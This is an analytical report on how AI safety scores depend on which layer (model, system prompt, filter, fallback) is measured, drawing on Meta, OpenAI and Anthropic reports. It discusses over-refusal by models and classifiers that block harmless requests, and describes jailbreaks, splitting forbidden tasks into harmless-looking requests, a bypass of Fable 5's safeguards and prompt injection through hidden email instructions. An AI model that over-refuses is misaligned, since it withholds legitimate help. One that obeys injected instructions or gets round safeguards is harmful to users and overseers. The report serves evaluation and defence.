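Meta published a broader on-and-off test in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta ran its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, alone and with Llama Guard 3 checking prompts, replies or both. The table gives the percentage change from the model alone in violations (replies that broke Meta's rules) and in false refusals, for four of the eight languages.

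| Language | Prompts checked: violations / false refusals | Replies checked: violations / false refusals | Both checked: violations / false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −76% / +95% | −75% / +25% | −86% / +102% |
| French | −38% / +27% | −45% / +4% | −59% / +29% |
| Hindi | −54% / +60% | −54% / +14% | −71% / +62% |
| Italian | −34% / +27% | −34% / +5% | −48% / +29% |

In English, checking replies prevented almost as many violations as checking prompts and caused about a quarter as many extra false refusals. A likely reason is that an alarming question can have a harmless answer. A prompt filter may flag the bereaved man's mention of self-harm, while a reply filter checks only the supportive answer.

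The two filters also missed many of the same cases. In English, the prompt filter alone left 24% of the violations and the reply filter alone left 25%. With both running, 14% remained, compared with the 6% expected if their misses had been independent.

Meta doesn't give the underlying rates, which makes the drawbacks hard to judge. A 102% rise in false refusals could mean a rise from 1% to about 2% or from 10% to about 20%. The tests were also internal, so outsiders can't repeat them.

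The results for separate kinds of harm probably depend on very few replies. For hate, the three setups cut violations by 36%, 82% and 91%, which match 4, 9 and 10 out of 11. For suicide and self-harm, the cuts were 62% with the prompt filter, 31% with the reply filter and 62% with both, which match 8, 4 and 8 out of 13. The prompt filter may be better than the reply filter at catching self-harm, but a difference of perhaps four replies is weak evidence.

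### Filters that block what the model would refuse

A filter can block many attacks and still add little safety. *SoK* (2025), a survey and comparison of guards, tested several around the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using nine kinds of jailbreak. Three of the guards that check prompts gave these averages:

| Guard | Share of attacks the guard let through | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
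| None | 100% | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard (first version) | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 13.5% |

Llama Guard blocked almost 30% of the attacks, but the success rate fell by only one percentage point. The clearest example is a set of 1,000 jailbreaks shared online, which was the same in every run. Llama Guard blocked 44% of them, yet the success rate fell only from 7.8% to 6.2%. If it had blocked successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often, the rate would have fallen to 4.4%. Most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway, which agrees with Karne's results.

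These averages depend heavily on one attack method. X-Teaming, which adjusts its messages over several turns of conversation, succeeded 91% of the time with no guard and 92% with GuardReasoner. Across the other eight methods, the average success rate falls from 15.2% with no guard to 3.7% with GuardReasoner. The overall average greatly understates how much the better guards help against these methods.

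One defence, SmoothLLM, made the model less safe. It makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and takes a vote among the replies. With SmoothLLM on, the average attack success rate rose to 30.3%, and the success rate of one multi-turn attack rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. A filter that only blocks text can't make attacks more successful, but SmoothLLM can because it changes what the model reads.

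The guards also blocked some harmless prompts. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to judge requests, flagged 22.1% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful.

Tests of a guard without a model don't show which prompts the model would have refused anyway. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that the success rates of Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation endpoint fell by 24% to 37% when unsafe prompts included jailbreaks. This result is useful for comparing guards, but a prompt that a guard misses does no harm if the model refuses it.

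### Counting the filter's refusals

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the guard's refusals separately from the model's. Their guards answer a blocked prompt with a fixed sentence, so the team could count those sentences and then count the model's own refusals among the remaining replies. In one test, they placed WildGuard in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and sent each model 100 harmful requests in each of two kinds of disguise.

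WildGuard produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. To measure its effect on safety separately, the team also ran the models without it. With one disguise, WildGuard blocked 28 of the 100 requests to InternVL3-8B, but attack success fell by only 9 points, from 57% to 48%. Across the four combinations of model and disguise, it blocked 28 to 30 requests and lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points.

When the testers gave WildGuard the original requests instead of the disguised ones, it blocked 98 of 100, and attack success fell to 1%. A deployed filter doesn't have this advantage, because an attacker sends only the disguised request. Zhang and colleagues found test software that stores both versions side by side, which makes it easy to give the filter the wrong one, but they found no published results from other groups that this mistake had inflated.

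The researchers also tested harmful requests with no disguise. WildGuard blocked all 100 as text but none as pictures of the same text, because it can't read images. How much this matters depends on the model. Without any guard, Qwen3-VL-8B gave a harmful answer to only 6% of the pictures, while Pixtral-12B did so for 60%. A guard that could read images cut Pixtral-12B's rate to 2%.

### Tuning the safeguards around a frozen model

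Many businesses can't retrain the model they use and can change only its instructions and filters. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tried to automate the tuning of both for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. He combined four optional safety instructions with three filter settings, giving 48 configurations, and tested each on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts.

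With no safeguards, the measured attack success rate was 48% for malware and 98% for jailbreaks. A filter alone cut these rates to as little as 38% and 90%. Using all four instructions without a filter left the rates almost unchanged, at 50% and 96%. An automatic search found configurations about as good as the best of the 48 configurations in roughly an eighth of the time.

The search method may be useful, but the safety figures are unreliable. The drop from 48% to 38% is a difference of five prompts. With one of the instructions switched on, measured malware success was 52% with a filter and 50% without. A filter that replaces harmful replies with refusals can't raise the success rate, so some of the differences must be noise.

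A more serious problem is that the same classifier both filtered the replies and scored the results. At one setting the filter replaced every reply that the classifier scored as more likely harmful than not, yet the classifier still counted 90% of jailbreaks as successes. It probably kept flagging exchanges after the filter had substituted a refusal, because it scores the prompt along with the reply. If so, the true success rate was much lower.

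The measure for harmless prompts has a similar flaw. Abdulkadir uses the share of final replies that the classifier flags as a rough sign of over-refusal. Adding a filter cut this share from 42% to 22%, but it did so by replacing answers to harmless questions with refusals, so over-refusal probably got worse.

### When the model changes

An on-and-off test measures the filter's effect for one model and one set of prompts. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard blocked 28 disguised requests of the same type for each model, but attack success fell by 9 points for InternVL3-8B and by 16 points for Pixtral-12B.

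The test also doesn't measure whether a model is safer than its predecessor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped 14% of Anthropic's automated attacks. An earlier Claude might have stopped 2% or 30%, and the effect of the classifiers on the newer model would have been the same. To compare the two models, Anthropic would have had to run the older one on the same attacks.

Anthropic's later tests covered several models, but the filters and test conditions also changed. For the last two systems, the company replaced four of the eight questions, increased the top reward and gave participants more help. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model mattered little because the classifiers largely determine how well the whole system resists attack. That is plausible for expert jailbreaks, since safety training stopped few of them in 2025, but it is an untested assumption for the newer models.

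Probes make it even harder to compare generations of models. A developer can reuse an old text classifier unchanged with a new model, but a probe's weights apply to the activations of one particular model, so the developer has to train a new probe for each model. To compare two generations behind an identical filter, the developer needs a filter that reads only text, even if the product now relies on a probe.

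## Developers' test reports and which layer each score describes

Most of the published scores for comparing one generation of models with the next come from the companies that make the assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic release a test report, usually called a system card, with each major model. Despite the name, many of the scores in these reports describe the model alone. Others describe the model with a system prompt or with its filters running, and a single report can contain all three kinds.

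### ChatGPT at its release

When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it said it had trained the model to refuse inappropriate requests and was using its moderation endpoint to "warn or block certain types of unsafe content". ChatGPT therefore launched with a filter, so anyone who measures progress since November 2022 is comparing one filtered product with another.

OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, an undated help page, lists both warnings and blocks as responses. A warning leaves a harmful reply on the screen, so it doesn't lower the harm rate as a block does. OpenAI gave no figures for how often it used each.

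OpenAI published no safety scores with the announcement. It credited reinforcement learning from human feedback with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", but warned that the model would still sometimes respond to harmful instructions. It also expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. We would need the original model's harm rate with and without a filter to tell how much of the later improvements came from the model and how much from the filter.

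### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-4 also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often when responding to sensitive requests, such as questions about self-harm or medical advice. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence openings that can lead a model to write abusive text, GPT-4 produced toxic output 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

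These scores describe the model. OpenAI attributed the gains to training, in which an automatic grader rewarded the model for refusing at the right times. It also recommended other safeguards, such as monitoring for abuse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* often analyses the whole system, including usage policies and access controls, but the 82% doesn't measure that system.

OpenAI compared GPT-4 with three earlier versions of ChatGPT for factual accuracy, while its safety chart includes only two older models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, both of which it offered to developers. Neither is quite the original ChatGPT, but they are close relatives of the model that ChatGPT used in November 2022, so the 82% is probably a fair guide to how much the model improved in the first few months.

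*DecodingTrust* (2023), an outside assessment of GPT models, also used RealToxicityPrompts. It found a "toxicity probability" of up to 32% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the prompts. With system prompts designed to provoke abuse, the figure reached 100% in some cases, even when the sentence openings were harmless. The 32% doesn't contradict OpenAI's 0.73%, because the two tests define their measures differently. But the results with hostile system prompts show that instructions can undo the effect of training, which a test without such instructions doesn't measure.

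### GPT-4V, with and without a filter

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can analyse images. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covers training and filters. For the training, OpenAI took harmful requests from its text data and replaced key words with pictures, so that a photo of a knife might stand for the word "kill". Two scores describe the trained model, which refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and every request for what OpenAI calls ungrounded inference, such as guessing someone's personality from a photo.

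A filter that reads only text would miss a picture of the words "How do I build a bomb?", just as WildGuard missed every picture in the test by Zhang and colleagues. To catch such pictures, OpenAI added a filter that extracts the words from an image and gives them moderation scores. The model and the refusal system together refused 100% of screenshots of requests that the model should refuse, which was OpenAI's internal target.

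The 97.2% and the 100% come from different tests, so the 2.8-point difference between them does not measure the filter's effect. Software that extracts words would do little on the first test, because a photo of a knife contains no words.

A model can also score well on refusal rates by refusing too much. About 16,000 blind and partially sighted people had tried GPT-4V through the app Be My Eyes, and testers repeatedly said they wanted to know what the people they met looked like. OpenAI trained the model to refuse many questions about people in images, and described these refusals as "fairly broad but imperfect". It was working on a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone. Any such change would lower the model's score on a test that counts only refusals.

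### Image generation, layer by layer

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator added to ChatGPT in March 2025, reports results with and without one of the safety layers. OpenAI trained the chat model to refuse some requests without starting the generator. If the chat model does start it, classifiers check the prompt and can block it. Other classifiers then check the finished picture, along with a model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies.

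OpenAI tested the system first with only these blocks and then with the chat model's refusals as well. The table gives the share of unsafe results and the share of permitted requests that the system refused.

| Prompts | Unsafe, blocks only | Unsafe, blocks and chat model | Over-refusal, blocks only | Over-refusal, blocks and chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by red teams | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
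| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red teams' prompts, the chat model's refusals removed about a third of the remaining unsafe results but more than doubled the over-refusals. On the real-world scenarios, the refusals barely changed either figure. Red teams write many borderline requests, and a cautious chat model probably has the most effect on those, both good and bad.

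OpenAI's calculation counts the filters first, so the chat model gets credit only for harm that the filters missed. In real use the chat model acts first, and it may stop many requests that the filters would also have blocked. The overall results have no row for the chat model's refusals alone, so we can't calculate the split in the other order. The chat model's 1.6 points on the red teams' prompts are probably less than it would have scored without the filters.

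In later versions, the first check on a request moved to a different layer. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, safety classifiers made this check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes "LLM-based policy checks" that run before the request reaches the generator. A refusal score for this stage would have reflected the chat model's training in 2025, but would reflect separate checks in 2026.

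OpenAI also tested Images 2.5 on difficult prompts that it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. The main version produced a safe picture for 77.0% of them, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and a forbidden picture got through for 1.09%. On the same prompts, the figures for Images 2.0 were 75.2%, 23.1% and 1.64%. The rise in safe pictures is statistically significant, while the fall in forbidden ones could be due to chance.

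For sexual content, the improvement is unusually easy to attribute to the safeguards. Both versions produced safe pictures for 10.4% of the prompts, and the share of prompts for which unsafe pictures got through fell from 2.07% to 0.52% because the safeguards blocked more. But these percentages match four pictures and one picture out of 193, so the whole improvement is a difference of three pictures.

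Adding the blocked and forbidden shares does not give the generator's harm rate, because some blocks happen before the generator starts, and nobody knows whether it would have made a forbidden picture or a harmless one.

### Claude Fable 5.1, with and without a system prompt

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives separate scores for the model and for the model with a system prompt. Anthropic also offers the same weights to approved users as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions.

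Anthropic ran its main safety tests on the model in two ways. On the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, the model had no system prompt. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, it had a near-final version of the prompt that users would get. Both runs left out the additional production safeguards, such as real-time probes and monitoring, so neither produced a deployed-system score. The API result is a model-only score, and the claude.ai result describes the model with a system prompt.

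The first test uses single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 94.67% on the API and 99.53% on claude.ai. The rate of harmful replies was therefore 91% lower on claude.ai (0.47%, compared with 5.33% on the API), with the same weights and no filter. The next table gives the same calculation for three earlier Claude models and shows how often each refused harmless requests about the same subjects.

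| Model | Harmful replies, API | Harmful replies, claude.ai | Reduction | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 91% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 85% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 60% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 76% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

On the API, the harmless response rate fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1, well outside the margins of error. Harmful replies therefore rose by about three quarters. On claude.ai, the rate was 99.54% for Fable 5 and 99.53% for Fable 5.1. Someone who saw only the claude.ai scores would miss that the model on its own had become less safe by this measure.

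The difference matters to people who use Claude through other companies' products. Claude.ai includes Anthropic's instructions, but an app whose developer wrote no safety instructions gives users something closer to the API result, unless Anthropic's other safeguards take effect. Anthropic says these safeguards helped make up for the model's weaker results in longer conversations, but it gives no scores for the complete product on these tests.

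If we count the model first, the system prompt gets 4.86 points of credit for Fable 5.1 and 2.60 for Fable 5. Without the prompt, Fable 5.1 gave more harmful replies than Fable 5, and with it, both gave slightly under 0.5%. The larger credit therefore doesn't show that Anthropic wrote better instructions for the newer model. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to test each model with the other's prompt.

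The prompt's effect also depends on how well the model follows it. Harmful replies fell by 91% for Fable 5.1 but only 60% for Opus 5. The prompts may have differed, but training may also have made Fable 5.1 better at following safety instructions. If so, part of the prompt's effect is due to training.

### What counts as a harmful reply

Anthropic grades this test strictly to detect many kinds of failure, so the 5.33% doesn't mean that the model gave dangerous help in one case out of 19. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence.

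A typical failure began with a refusal. In one case, the model declined to give the dose a user had asked for but then described specific ways to make an injection safer. Many such replies discouraged drug use, yet the grader counted them as harmful because they included practical detail, which a nurse at a needle exchange might also give.

Strict grading is useful for finding problems, and it can compare two models fairly if their failures are about equally serious. But if the new model's extra failures are mostly safety advice after a refusal, the failure count rises faster than the harm. Anthropic reports that the claude.ai system prompt substantially reduces this kind of advice, so the 91% drop probably includes many mild cases. A count weighted by severity, like the four levels that Yin and colleagues used for BingoGuard, would show how much serious harm the prompt prevents.

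### Longer conversations

Single requests are an easier test than conversations. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, experts describe a user's character, goals and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Each subject has its own grading rules, so the rows in the next table can't be compared with each other.

| Subject | Fable 5.1, API | Fable 5.1, claude.ai | Fable 5, API | Fable 5, claude.ai |
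|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 84% (± 6) | 100% | 88% (± 5) | 98% (± 2) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Election integrity | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) | 88% (± 6) | 93% (± 5) |

For child safety, the system prompt raised Fable 5.1's score from 84% to 100%. The model refused clearly abusive requests with or without the prompt. Without it, however, the model sometimes accepted a user's claim to want information for research or child protection, and gave too much detail. The gap between Fable 5.1's and Fable 5's scores on the API is within the margin of error, so the test gives no good evidence that the model itself changed.

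The self-harm results show how much a score can depend on the form of the test. On the API, Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 99.30% on single messages about suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of long conversations on the subject. The bereaved man who asks for advice would probably get a good first reply from the model alone, but a long conversation would be riskier.

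Anthropic found that the model sometimes agreed that self-harm can bring relief, even while discouraging the user from doing it. Before the launch, it added an instruction to the claude.ai prompt that steers Claude away from describing self-harm as effective. Adding an instruction like this is much faster than retraining a model. If the 94% score was measured with the new instruction, it may be slightly too favourable, because Anthropic wrote the instruction after studying failures in this kind of test.

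The system prompt had no clear effect on conversations about elections. Fable 5.1 scored 90% without it and 88% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A system prompt gives specific instructions, so we shouldn't expect it to help equally with every subject.

### Requests to a coding agent

The score for Claude Code, a tool in which Claude works as a programming agent, also measures the model with a system prompt. Anthropic ran the test with Claude Code's usual system prompt but without additional safeguards. It tested Fable 5.1 ten times on each of 61 malicious requests, such as requests to write malware or software that monitors people without their consent. The model refused 90.3% of the time, which leaves about 59 of the 610 attempts without a refusal.

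Anthropic also tested 61 permitted requests, including checks of websites for vulnerabilities, and the model helped with 98.4% of them. Opus 5 helped with slightly more, 99.7%, but refused only 83.6% of the malicious requests. Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% of the malicious requests, two or three more attempts than Fable 5.1 refused.

These results don't show how much the prompt contributed, because Anthropic ran the test only with the prompt in place. They also aren't comparable with the 94.67% from the API, which comes from different requests. Even within one system card, readers have to check each test separately. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Anthropic left its blocking classifiers on and let them pass requests to an older model.

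### Over-refusal as a test of the model

Loosening a blocking filter can lower a product's over-refusal rate, though adding one can't. In an invented example, a model refuses 0.34% of harmless requests and a filter blocks 2% of the rest. If the company loosens the filter so that it blocks 1% instead, the product's over-refusal rate falls from 2.33% to 1.34% without any change to the model. A fall in over-refusal is therefore weak evidence of better training when we don't know whether the filters changed.

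Anthropic's tables don't have this problem because no blocking filter was running. On the API there was no system prompt either, so the 0% for Fable 5.1 measures the model alone. Adding the system prompt raised the rate to 0.34%, and raised it for every other model in the table. Like a filter, the prompt prevents harmful replies but also some harmless ones, though few here.

Training can lower over-refusal. An early version of GPT-4 refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI then rewarded the model for answering questions it could safely answer, and the later version suggested several places. In the 2025 image generator, however, the chat model's trained refusals raised over-refusal by up to 8.5 points.

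A low over-refusal rate is good evidence that a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones only if its harm rate is also low, because a model that agrees to everything never over-refuses. Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests on the API, but it also gave more harmful replies than Fable 5. It therefore seems more permissive, and these results don't show that it is better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

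The API results for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 are more encouraging. Fable 5 gave slightly fewer harmful replies (3.06% against 3.33%) and over-refused less often (0.01% against 0.59%). No filter or system prompt could have caused these differences, so they must come from the models. The cause may be safety training, or greater general capability that helps Fable 5 understand requests better.

The refusal rate on the harmless requests in this test is already 0%, so only harder questions can measure further improvement. On a set of political prompts, the model without a system prompt refused 2.1%, compared with 5.1% for its predecessor. It also treated opposing views more evenly, scoring 98.3% compared with 94.9%.

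Users may get far more refusals than these figures suggest. The tests were run with the safeguards off, so the results would not include false alarms like the one "What is protein?" triggered in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's classifiers to still block some harmless cybersecurity work, though less often than Fable 5's did at launch.

### Comparing scores across years

GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in 2023, and Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67% in 2026. Both scores are for a model without filters, but the lower one in 2026 isn't evidence that models became less safe, because almost everything else about the tests was different.

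| Release | Prompts | What the testers counted | What was running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Requests for disallowed content | Replies that broke OpenAI's rules | Model |
| GPT-4V, 2023 | Requests for illicit advice | Refusals | Model |
| GPT-4V, 2023 | Screenshots of forbidden requests | Refusals | Model and refusal system |
| GPT-4o images, 2025 | Red-team conversations and other sets | Results that broke OpenAI's rules | Filters, with and without the chat model's refusals |
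| Images 2.5, 2026 | Prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures | Safe, blocked and forbidden pictures | Whole safety system |
| Fable 5.1 on the API, 2026 | Harmful requests in seven languages | Replies that gave no help with the harm | Model |
| Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, 2026 | Harmful requests in seven languages | Replies that gave no help with the harm | Model and system prompt |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Malicious coding requests | Refusals | Model and system prompt |

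A refusal rate and a harmless response rate would differ even on the same replies. A model that answers a question about drugs with a helpline number gives a harmless response, but a tester who counts refusals might not count it as one. A model that refuses and then adds practical detail could pass a refusal test and fail Anthropic's test.

The rules also change. OpenAI tried to stop its earlier DALL·E image generators from producing any pictures of public figures, but for GPT-4o it allowed pictures of adult public figures, subject to its other rules. An ordinary picture of a president could count as a failure under the first policy and a success under the second.

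A company's scores can change from report to report even when the model doesn't. Anthropic notes that its figures for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because of "routine evaluation updates". For Fable 5.1, it also replaced its multi-turn test on influence operations, such as networks of fake accounts, with a broader one that counts partial help as harmful, so a model that passed the old test could fail the new one. Anthropic gives updated results for the older models, so readers can compare models within one card, but not figures from different cards.

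Readers can link comparisons from different reports in a chain only if each comparison would come out the same on the other test. Under that assumption, if model B gives half as many harmful replies as model A on one test, and model C gives half as many as model B on the next, then C should give a quarter as many as A. But GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 5.6 on requests for disallowed content and 8.9 on RealToxicityPrompts, a difference of 1.6 times. If five links in a chain were each wrong by that ratio in the same direction, the total would be wrong by a factor of about ten.

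The best comparison would run old and new models on the same prompts, with the same grader and without filters or a system prompt. Anthropic's API results come close, but its main table for Fable 5.1 goes back only to other Claude 5 models. OpenAI has never released the weights of the model behind the original ChatGPT, so only OpenAI could run a current test on it.

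## One set of weights released with different safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model weights as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations. Comparing them therefore comes close to testing a product in real use with its safeguards on and off.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The public version had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its replies. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered it instead, and the product notified the user of the switch. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had added the same kind of fallback to another classifier, which covered work on building frontier AI models.

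Mythos 5 ran without the cybersecurity classifiers. Its first users came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic also planned a version for biology researchers with the cybersecurity classifiers but without the biology and chemistry ones. Including that version, three products share one set of weights, and each has its own deployed-system score.

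According to early data from Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In the other sessions, users got essentially the same performance as from Mythos 5. The percentage is based on sessions rather than requests, so a programming session with hundreds of requests would count even if only one was flagged.

The average also combines users with very different rates, because Anthropic chose to send most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. A biology student might have gotten answers from the older model every day, while a novelist might never have used it. The rate also doesn't show how many flags were justified. Harmful requests are rare, so most flags were probably false alarms, like the one for "What is protein?".

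Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the same way in September. Opus 4.8 still answered requests that the cybersecurity classifiers flagged, but the newer Claude Opus 5 took over flagged requests about biology and AI research.

### Why Fable 5.1 matches an older model on cyber tasks

The weights behind Fable 5.1 are very good at attacking software. In one test, Anthropic gave its models known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked them to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to do something the software should prevent. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Yet Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's performance on cyber tasks as "nearly identical" to Opus 4.8's.

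This is because the classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so the fallback model, Opus 4.8, did the tasks and Fable 5.1 was given Opus 4.8's score. Anthropic doesn't report separate cyber results for Fable 5.1, so readers can't check how close the two models are.

In June, Anthropic also tested Fable 5 with the classifiers set to block flagged requests instead of passing them on, and reported that the model made no progress on any of the cyber tasks. The same weights behind the same classifiers can therefore score zero or about as well as Opus 4.8, depending on whether the classifiers block flagged requests or pass them on.

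The match with Opus 4.8 holds only when the classifiers fire. The June tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards, and a real attacker would probably try. Anthropic also allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, because defenders do this more than attackers. Users therefore get the new model's full ability for that work.

Testers at Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried splitting forbidden tasks into requests that each looked harmless. In about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, they never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they got one by combining its replies with the work of a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. The classifiers evidently don't catch everything that could contribute to an attack, though these testers gained little from what got through.

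Mythos 5.1 has the strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic has released, so the weights' potential for harm rose between June and September. The public product stayed at about the level of Opus 4.8 because of the safeguards around the model, not because of safer training.

### A safer product without a new model

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

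The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The announcement describes no change to the weights, and Lacsina's *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* says that the underlying model "hasn't fundamentally changed". If the weights did stay the same, the improvement came entirely from the new classifier.

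Anthropic says the improved classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first version was too strict.

It is harder to say how much harm the new classifier prevents. When Anthropic tried the reported tasks on other models, several, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Opus 4.8 also receives the requests the new classifier blocks, so a blocked user might still get much the same answer, unless Opus 4.8 refuses or its own filters block the answer. The 99% measures how often the classifier keeps Fable 5 from answering, not how often the user gets no help.

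Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but its explanation is plausible. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic believes the Amazon technique unblocked only requests within this margin. A tester who counts every unblocked request as a success would report a higher attack success rate than one who counts only dangerous replies.

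Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports Anthropic's account that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". By that account, the verdict also covered the old safeguards, which the Amazon researchers had got around, so we can't tell from it how much the new classifier added.

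Someone who tried the Amazon technique on Fable 5 in June and again in July would have got very different results under the same product name, and might reasonably have assumed that Anthropic had retrained the model. Safety scores for hosted products should therefore include the test date as well as the product name.

### A safeguard that made a test result worse

Anthropic's tests of prompt injection probably show a real case of a fallback making a product less safe. The victim of a prompt injection attack is the user. For example, an attacker might send her an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of private messages, and her AI agent might follow them when she asks it to summarise her inbox.

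Anthropic tested coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. This gave Shade advantages that real attackers seldom have, since they don't know the exact setup they will face and risk detection with every attempt.

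Anthropic ran the test with and without activation probes that check the agent's tool outputs for injected instructions. The cybersecurity and biology classifiers, with their fallbacks, stayed on in both cases. The results below are for models with thinking turned on, which means they reason in writing before they reply.

| Model | Attack success without probes | Attack success with probes | Requests answered by Opus 4.8, without probes |
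|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 95% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 99% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 57% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0% |

The probes cut the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. Without probes, Fable 5.1 appears to be about 30 times as easy to hijack as Sonnet 5, which seems strange for Anthropic's strongest public model.

The last column explains most of the difference. The cybersecurity classifier flagged nearly everything in Fable 5.1's test, presumably because the scenarios and the injected instructions looked like hacking. Opus 4.8 therefore answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, so the 9.26% is almost entirely Opus 4.8's score. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 9.77% of the time. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded.

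Anthropic built the cybersecurity classifier to stop people from using a powerful model to attack others. In this test, the classifier passed the victim's work to an older model that was apparently easier to fool. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Someone who tested each safeguard separately, on the harm it was designed to prevent, could easily have missed the problem.

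### Why the 369 requests are not a random sample

At Opus 4.8's rate, we would expect about 36 successes in 369 attempts, so luck doesn't explain Fable 5.1's zero. But the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and may have kept from it the ones most likely to succeed. The result therefore doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack if it had answered all the requests.

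The classifier let through the requests it rated least like cyberattacks. Their hidden instructions may have been weaker, or of a kind that Opus 4.8 would also have ignored. The 369 requests may also have come from only a few scenarios, since two scenarios with 200 attempts each could supply them all. In nine of the 40 scenarios, no attack succeeded, and if the 369 came from those, we can learn very little from them about the difference between the two models.

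A second test, which gives better evidence, used the same 40 scenarios but a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 itself, and again no attack on it succeeded. The overall success rate was 56.87%, so the attacks on Opus 4.8 must have succeeded almost 90% of the time.

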